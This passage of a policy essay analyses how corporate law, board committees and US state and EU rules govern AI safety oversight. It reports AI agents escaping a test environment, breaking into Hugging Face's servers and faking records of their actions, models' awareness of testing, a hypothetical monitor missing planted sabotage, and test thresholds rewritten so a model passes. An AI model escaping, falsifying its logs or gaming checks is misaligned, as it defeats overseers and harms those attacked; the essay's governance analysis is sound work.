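In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, another Delaware judge, ruled that corporate officers owe an oversight duty too. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed women himself. Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. Like directors, they are liable only if they act in bad faith. In March he dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the problem.

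At an AI company, the duty could apply to a head of safety who is a corporate officer and deliberately hides from the board that the monitoring of a dangerous model does not work. It might help her resist a chief executive who wants her to stay quiet, since she could say that silence would put her at legal risk. That risk is small in practice, because the board normally decides whether to sue an officer. In 2021, Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing them.

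### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

No Delaware court has ruled on whether a developer of frontier models needs a board-level reporting system for AI safety, but lawyers could argue from *Marchand* and the first Boeing ruling that it does. Under those rulings, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks on which their company's survival depends. A model that helped someone cause mass deaths could ruin its developer, just as contaminated ice cream nearly ruined Blue Bell. On this argument, the directors need regular reports on model safety, and a general discussion of "risk" once a year is not enough.

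Anthropic has made the second step easy to defend. It warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main part of the prospectus deal with risks, nearly twice as many as describe the business. Anthropic also concedes that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list does not prove that the directors worry about every item, but an Anthropic director could hardly claim later that she had thought safety was a minor issue.

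This inference is weaker for Alphabet or Microsoft, which earn most of their money from other products. Blue Bell, by contrast, made only ice cream, and although Boeing had four divisions, airliners brought in more than 60% of its revenue in 2017. A judge might decide that AI safety is central to Google DeepMind but not to Alphabet, although this becomes harder to defend as Alphabet puts its models into most of what it sells.

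### Business risks and breaches of law

Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, and Delaware judges treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. In her 2026 ruling, Zurn quotes an earlier judge's summary: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors can decide how much business risk a company takes, but they may not knowingly let it break the law, however profitable that would be.

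A Delaware judge applied this distinction in 2022 when he dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products, and thousands of customers had installed it. The shareholders complained that a board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for about two years. The judge reasoned that the directors had broken no law and that protecting a company from criminals is ordinarily a matter of business risk. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, though he could imagine liability in an extreme case.

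The theft of a frontier model would probably closely resemble the SolarWinds case. The release of a model that proved more dangerous than expected might too, if no statute required the company to test or protect the model in a particular way. This is the weakest point in the argument that directors already have a legal duty to monitor AI safety.

New laws are strengthening directors' legal duties. If a statute requires a company to follow its published safety framework, a serious departure from the framework may break the law. Suppose Larkfield's auditors tell the directors that the sales department has switched off the biology filter for a customer, and that the framework forbids this. Directors who knowingly let it continue would be tolerating a breach of law. If the auditors had reported only that the new model was better at biology than expected, whether to sell it would still be a business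 judgement.

An earlier accident can also change what a board is expected to notice. Zurn required red flags to resemble the disaster that followed, which ruled out many of the reports about Boeing's factories. Since July 2026, OpenAI's directors have known that the company's agents can leave a test environment and break into another company's servers. A similar break-in would be easier to connect to that warning than Boeing's missing bolts were to reports about tools and untrained staff. But the company has since paused training and changed its controls, and under Delaware law even an inadequate attempt to fix a problem usually defeats a claim of bad faith.

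### Proving bad faith from the minutes

Bad faith requires more than gross negligence, which Delaware judges already treat as close to recklessness. Directors who try to oversee a risk but do it badly are not liable. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, but seldom have direct evidence of what the directors knew.

Shareholders usually look for evidence in the company's own documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, inspect a company's books and records before they sue. In the first Boeing case, the evidence included emails between directors. Weil (2021), a law firm's alert, quotes Zurn's view that it was reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". So if the minutes never mention safety, a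 judge may assume that the directors never discussed it. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a version of the same advice on CLS Blue Sky Blog, therefore urges boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The right now covers mainly formal records, such as minutes, papers given to directors for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent. To see anything else, such as emails, a shareholder must show a compelling reason and provide clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

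The change matters for AI companies, where people have sent important warnings by private message. A shareholder could still discover that a board had no safety committee and never discussed safety, which was most of the case against Blue Bell. It would be much harder to learn that a director had written to a colleague about a dangerous test result and then done nothing more about it. Formal records can also help the defence. In the door plug case, Boeing's lawyers used the committee's own papers to show how much its members had discussed.

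### Companies outside Delaware

American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes about its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where judges often look to Delaware's decisions but do not have to follow them. Among foreign developers, French law governs Mistral's directors and Chinese law governs DeepSeek's.

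SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to bar derivative suits from shareholders who own less than a fixed share of the stock, which can be as high as 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion. Hardly anybody except the founder and a few investment funds owns that much of such a company, and large funds rarely sue the boards of companies they invest in.

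Delaware companies can reincorporate in another state. A founder who controls the votes might prefer a state where shareholders find it harder to sue, and Delaware's lawmakers know this. They passed the 2025 amendments after several prominent companies left, so the state is under some pressure not to make the oversight duty stricter.

### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh other interests besides shareholders'. This gives the directors more freedom to delay a profitable model. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term", The Straits Times reported.

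Directors of an ordinary company, like those of a public benefit corporation, may delay a dangerous product because releasing it could harm the company, and judges rarely second-guess them. Public benefit status matters more when a delay would help the public but clearly cost shareholders money, even in the long run.

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations gives outsiders very little power to force a delay. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people stand to benefit from the company's purpose. Someone injured by a model might sue over the injury, but could not sue the directors for balancing the interests badly. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can do that. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

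A small group of concerned investors could now meet the $2 million requirement, which is little more than a millionth of Anthropic's expected $1.5 trillion valuation. Enforcing the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is far harder. Sharma reports that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously from a year before they sue until the case ends.

Few shareholders have sued, although it is easy for them to do so, and there seems to be no Delaware decision that holds directors liable for striking this balance badly. The test is lenient. Directors meet it if their decision is informed and free of personal conflict, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Even if they fail it, the statute does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says otherwise, so shareholders can seldom expect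 damages. Most people who buy shares also want the company to earn more, so they have little reason to pay for a suit that would make it earn less.

The OpenAI Foundation is an exception because it has a charitable mission and owns far more than 2% of OpenAI's commercial company. But it can also replace the company's directors, which is quicker than suing them.

### Which committee has the job

Anthropic's board has a two-person committee for safety and risk. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, as Anthropic emphasised when he joined the board. He should therefore be familiar with withholding a product until the evidence is good enough and with how regulators examine a company's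 claims.

Neither member made his career in AI research, and Narasimhan also has a large company to run. The committee has only two members, so it has no majority when they disagree and loses half its knowledge if one resigns.

The committee helps oversee model safety, but Sharma and KSL don't mention any power to block a release. A committee with this task would probably satisfy a Delaware judge if it met regularly, received bad news as well as good, and kept minutes. The oversight duty requires directors to monitor a risk but lets them decide how much power to give the committee.

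Other large companies have assigned AI oversight to committees with wider duties. Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has covered it along with subjects such as privacy and competition. Alphabet has relied on its Audit and Compliance Committee, which oversees many risks. In 2024 shareholders rejected a proposal, opposed by the company, to add AI oversight to that committee's charter. Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee as well as its privacy committee. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to AI developers, has assigned information security to its audit committee. These assignments date from 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise them.

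An audit committee that covers AI as one subject among many looks uncomfortably like Boeing's before the crashes, which handled "risk" in general and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. But Zurn did not prescribe a structure, and she made clear that directors have wide discretion to design their own. An audit committee that spent an hour on dangerous capabilities at every meeting would be in a stronger legal position than a safety committee that seldom met. AI safety may not get that hour, however, because an audit committee also has to deal with the accounts, which have fixed deadlines. The White House accord of September 2026 goes further and calls for a board committee.

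### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the best evidence on whether committees and risk officers reduce danger, because many banks with different arrangements faced the same crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength of risk management at more than seventy large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high compared with the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

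Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets in the next.

The study cannot prove that the arrangements caused the results. Cautious directors may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans, in which case the directors' caution would explain the results. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Their score also combines the officer's status with the committee's quality, so it is little help in judging what a committee achieves alone. For AI companies, the most useful detail may be the pay comparison. A head of safety who earns a small fraction of what the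 head of research earns probably has less influence, whatever their positions on the organisation chart.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though it had a risk committee. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. When it announced a large loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for about $100 billion the next. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

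The Federal Reserve, its main supervisor, found in a review published that April that managers had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks and that the directors had not held the managers to account. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising fast. Its risk committee met 18 times that year, compared with 7 the year before, so a lack of meetings was not the problem.

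The bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers responded to one breach by changing the assumptions in their model, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. The Federal Reserve also blamed itself, because its supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but were slow to force the bank to correct them.

AI companies could easily repeat that mistake. A company can make a model that exceeds a danger threshold look safe by rewriting the test or raising the threshold, and there may be legitimate technical reasons for doing either. A board safety committee could guard against this by requiring managers to get its approval before changing a test or threshold that a model has just failed, and by asking to see the result under the old rules as well.

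## Laws that reach inside the company

Delaware's courts let directors choose how to oversee a dangerous product, but legislators have begun to narrow that choice for AI companies. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has added a code of practice to its AI Act. A disclosure law requires a company to publish how it makes safety decisions, a prescriptive rule specifies who must make or oversee them, and an audit law requires an outside check.

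None of these rules requires a company to have a safety council, but they affect any council that exists. Disclosure rules let outsiders find out whether the council has a veto. Prescriptive rules can assign work to the council or a board committee even if the chief executive would rather it weren't done, and audit rules let an auditor read the council's minutes.

### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

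Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

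The framework has to cover ten subjects, two of which concern a safety council directly. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures. The company chooses the content, so it could comply by describing a council with a veto, a council that only advises, or one executive who decides alone.

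Once the company has published its framework, the law requires the company to follow it until the company changes it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A chief executive can therefore lawfully remove the council's veto and explain why up to 30 days later, whereas Larkfield's model charter requires 60 days' notice before the change.

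SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework may not cover promises that appear only in a company's voluntary policy. OpenAI keeps its legal *Frontier Governance Framework* separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. A misleading promise in a voluntary policy could still violate SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

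The important duty for models that stay inside the company is a confidential report. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

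The Hugging Face break-in shows how much this leaves out. Nobody was hurt, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Some agents faked parts of the record of their own actions, which might have made the incident reportable if the deception was aimed at OpenAI's monitoring and was serious enough. But a lawyer could plausibly argue that the deception did not meet both conditions, and that OpenAI had no duty to tell California that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

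### New York's regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's almost word for word, with the same thresholds and the same ten subjects. But New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

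The larger difference is that New York has created an office to implement its act. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. It can adopt rules, including extra reporting requirements, and recovers its costs from the companies it oversees. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

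DIGIT also has more say over the timing of reports on internal use. A company needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must also register. Those that don't risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for firms of this size, but the act also forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

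Some New York politicians want to go beyond disclosure. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a New York State Senate bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for the contents of frameworks. Another State Senate bill would have outside verifiers check whether a company follows its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency switches that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such a requirement would bring the law much closer to the halt powers in a council's charter, and legislators would have to decide who may use the switches.

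### What whistleblowers can tell, and to whom

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", the people whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause for their belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Under the act, if the company dismisses her, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons, so it would have to explain the dismissal in detail to a judge even if it had refused to do so publicly.

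Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. No other part of SB 53 requires a company to give its board safety information. A report shared this way may also count as a warning under the directors' oversight duty, since they would find it hard to claim later that they had not been told.

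The protection depends heavily on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked closely with METR, and this part of SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to METR even if it concerned a real danger. Whether the researchers could rely on other reports they had made inside the company depends on facts that OpenAI has not published.

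People in other jobs have less protection under the act. A sales engineer who discovers that someone has switched off a safety filter is probably not a covered employee, although he can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. An outside expert on a safety council is not an employee, so a company that appoints outsiders to its council, as Larkfield does, should give them a contractual right to go to the authorities.

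Illinois has copied most of these rules and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out California's detailed provision on the burden of proof but amended its general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of breaches, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* explains. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general employment law.

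### Prescription in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act requires providers to assess and reduce these risks but does not prescribe a management structure.

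That description is in the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting. In one of the chapter's commitments, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The same three headings appear in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how an imaginary developer might write such commitments.

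The code divides responsibility into four jobs:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. Its members supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring belong to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and challenges them. This executive must not also run the research or product business.
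- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the arrangements work and tells the overseers.

This division of responsibilities is close to the three lines model, with the board at the top. A company that assigns responsibilities this way counts as fulfilling this part of the commitment, but it may choose another division that suits its structure. The rule on monitoring restricts companies the most. Under it, a company could hardly leave monitoring to a head of safety who reports to the head of research.

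The promise of resources covers staff, money, computing power and access to information. This could help a council whose members cannot get test results or time on the company's machines. Risk culture is much harder to check. A company might survey its employees on whether they feel able to challenge a decision, but those who are afraid to do so may also be afraid to answer truthfully.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is surprising given how vague its own framework is. The company may have given the Commission details that it has not published.

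Meta still has to obey the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company that does not sign the code can demonstrate compliance by other means, but it must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission has also warned such companies to expect more requests for information. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, gaining access to models, ordering a company to recall a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

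### Audit in Illinois

With SB 315, Illinois became the first American state to require an outsider to check what a frontier developer discloses. The law firm Cooley's commentary, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, the House passed it 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

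Under the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later. From 2028, a large frontier developer must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

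The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may forbid her to take notes or copy documents, and may require her to read everything on its premises. Her report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules.

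Because the act uses the word "empowerment", an auditor can examine how much authority safety staff have in practice, as well as who has been appointed. A company that appoints a head of safety, gives her four staff and rejects every objection she makes has designated someone but hardly empowered her. An auditor could compare her budget with those of the teams she reviews, check how quickly she gets test results, and count how often managers follow her advice. But the act does not define "empowerment", so the first few auditors will largely decide how closely to check for it.

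Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act entitles these officials only to a version with permitted redactions, even if they ask for more. It also does not require anyone to give the report to the board. Directors can ask for it, and a board safety committee should, but an internal auditor would normally report to them without being asked.

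The ban on financial interests prevents auditors from owning shares in their clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did.

An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that applied voluntarily. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models, whereas Illinois relies on a penalty. Certifying bodies could, however, compete for customers by being lenient. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct to the state.

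### The rules side by side

| Law or code | Who is covered | What it requires of governance | Who sees the result | Sanction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that describes internal governance; share staff reports with directors quarterly | Public (framework); emergency office (summaries on internal use) | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
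| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | Publish and follow a detailed framework that describes internal governance | Public (framework); DIGIT (summaries on internal use) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance; provide resources; promote a healthy risk culture | The Commission; usually the public only in summary | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Act duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
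| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit that covers senior staff's powers; share staff reports with directors quarterly | Public and state officials (redacted audit report) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (early version) | Developers that apply | Meet the standards of a private certifying body | Certifying body | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection | Bill from 2025 |
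| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None for councils or boards; auditors join a state register | Public (register) | Complaints of misconduct to the state | Bill from 2025 |

### A chief executive overrides the council

A hypothetical case shows what these rules would reveal. In early 2028 an AI company wants its staff to use a new model to automate much of their research. Testers plant 100 attempts at sabotage in the model's work, and the monitoring system misses 30. On 7 February the safety council advises against using the model until engineers have improved the monitoring. The next day the chief executive overrides the council, and staff start to use the model. The company's framework gives the council an advisory role and leaves the decision to the chief executive. The company operates in all three states and the EU, and it has signed the European code.

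In California, the company does not have to report the override to anyone. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so internal use does not count. The Office of Emergency Services should get a summary of the company's risk assessment by about early May. That summary could describe the test and the safeguards without mentioning that the council objected.

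The company also breaks no promise by overriding the council, because the framework allows it. If the framework had required the council's consent, the company would have broken the law on 8 February, but the attorney general would still need someone to tell him about it. The company would also risk a penalty if it announced that its council had supported the decision.

A council member whose job includes assessing these risks could write to the attorney general on the day of the override. The law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that using the model created a specific and substantial danger. She could also use the anonymous channel, and the directors would then see her report by about May. The company would not have to share the report with the chief executive if she accused him of wrongdoing.

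New York's DIGIT would get a summary on its own quarterly schedule, with the same gap. The gap would be easier to close there, because the office could use its rule-making power to require companies to report overrides. A short form with the date, the council's advice, the reason for rejecting it and the safeguards in place would be enough. Regulators could then see how often each company overrode its council.

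Of these rules, only the European code clearly makes someone above the chief executive responsible for watching for such decisions. A board committee that oversees systemic risk and receives assurance from internal auditors ought to hear about an override. But the code's commitment sets no deadline for telling the committee, and a committee that meets quarterly might not learn of the override until May either.

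The Commission would probably find out later, if at all. Signatories report to it on each model by the time the model is put on the market. The Commission could demand the council's minutes earlier, but only if it suspected something. It is also less clear how far the AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

In Illinois, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the council's minutes. If she delivered her report on 1 December 2028, the company would have to publish a redacted copy by the end of the month, nearly eleven months after the override. She could not call the override a deviation, since the framework permits it, but she could cite it as evidence of how little power the safety staff have. The company might remove that passage from the published copy to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets.

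By then its staff would have used the model for most of a year. Only an employee who decides to take the risk is likely to tell an authority within days. The company's board could improve on all four regimes by adding one sentence to the council's charter that requires the chief executive to notify the board safety committee in writing before any override takes effect.

### Paper compliance and other objections

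Critics of disclosure laws worry that companies will produce good documents and change little else. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. It calls the law a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

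Part of the problem is that companies have an incentive to publish vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones and so less likely to lead to a penalty. Google's framework, for example, does not name the body that decides, so it would be hard to prove that the company had used the wrong one. The American penalties are also small. The smallest company that the American laws treat as a large developer has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, or 3%.

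Disclosure has some value even if the penalties are low. Employees can quote the framework to a manager who ignores it, and directors can ask why the company isn't following it. The loss of trust from an attorney general's lawsuit may also hurt a company much more than the penalties. But the objection is largely right about laws that rely on disclosure alone. New York's requirement for detail helps somewhat, and minimum standards would help more.

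Prescriptive rules can also produce empty compliance. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a busy risk committee, and an AI company could appoint a chief risk officer without giving her any influence. Illinois's requirement that auditors assess whether senior staff have real power could therefore be the most useful provision in any of these laws, if auditors take it seriously.

Companies may also fear that reports will expose their secrets or show attackers where a model is weak. All three states allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, exempt the confidential reports from public-records laws, and restrict which officials may read the reports on internal use. The few officials who read a summary pose a modest risk compared with the hundreds of employees who already know the details. The risk would grow if more governments received copies. *New York Could Share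 Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Officials could then compare what a company has told each of them, but a break-in at the platform would expose all the shared reports at once.

The burden on companies looks bearable. The three American laws are so similar that a developer can probably write one framework for all of them and apply the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). Their support is weak evidence that compliance is cheap, since large companies can tolerate costs that would hurt smaller rivals. However, the revenue threshold exempts those rivals from the most demanding duties.

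Under that revenue threshold, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing does not count as a large frontier developer. It would not have to publish a framework, report on internal use or hire an auditor, even if its staff used a very dangerous model every day. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover it.

Malackowski and Malackowski make the more practical objection that the Illinois audit law "describes a profession that does not exist". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* replies, in effect, that the delay until 2028 gives people roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. That may be enough time to learn to check who approved a launch and whether the monitoring was on, because auditors in other industries do similar work. It is probably not enough to settle how to judge whether a company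 has measured a new danger correctly.

The federal government could also displace the state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that announced a national policy of minimizing the burden on AI companies and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that the RAISE Act might meet federal opposition because of the order. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

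California and New York can let companies meet state incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, if those rules also require equally strong independent audits. If Congress overrode the states with a law that required only disclosure, companies would gain a single set of rules, but nobody would have to check whether the people in charge of safety have any power.

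## Attorneys general, the White House accord and other commitments short of statute

A regulator can strengthen a company's safety oversight without a new law if the company needs something from the regulator. In 2025, OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained written promises about a board committee that can stop a model's release. The accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for board committees, but the companies gave nobody the power to enforce it.

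### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

State attorneys general supervise charities. The non-profit that controls OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

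OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 that lasted more than a year. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed the company until it agreed to leave the non-profit in control. Bonta's office set out its terms in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring.

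Under the memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee can block a launch that Altman has approved, without having to show that anyone broke the rules. This protects against managers loosening a threshold to get a model through.

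OpenAI promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would also give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. If a launch is such an action, it needs the committee's approval, although OpenAI does not mention this step in its published release procedure. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval.

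It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Under both states' published terms, the committee's power to halt applies to releases, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Because the committee also oversees model development, it could argue that stopping a dangerous test is another way of reducing risk.

Both states also required the directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who argued for keeping an unsafe launch date to protect the share price would break this rule, but she could argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission.

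The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security.

### What the attorneys general hear, and what they can do

OpenAI must notify Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority. It must also promptly send him the contract on the approval right and any material amendments to it. The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the Foundation's right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. Jennings receives advance notice of significant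 changes in corporate governance.

The company's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. But these rules mostly cover changes in structure. OpenAI does not have to tell either state when the safety committee halts a model or when managers ignore it.

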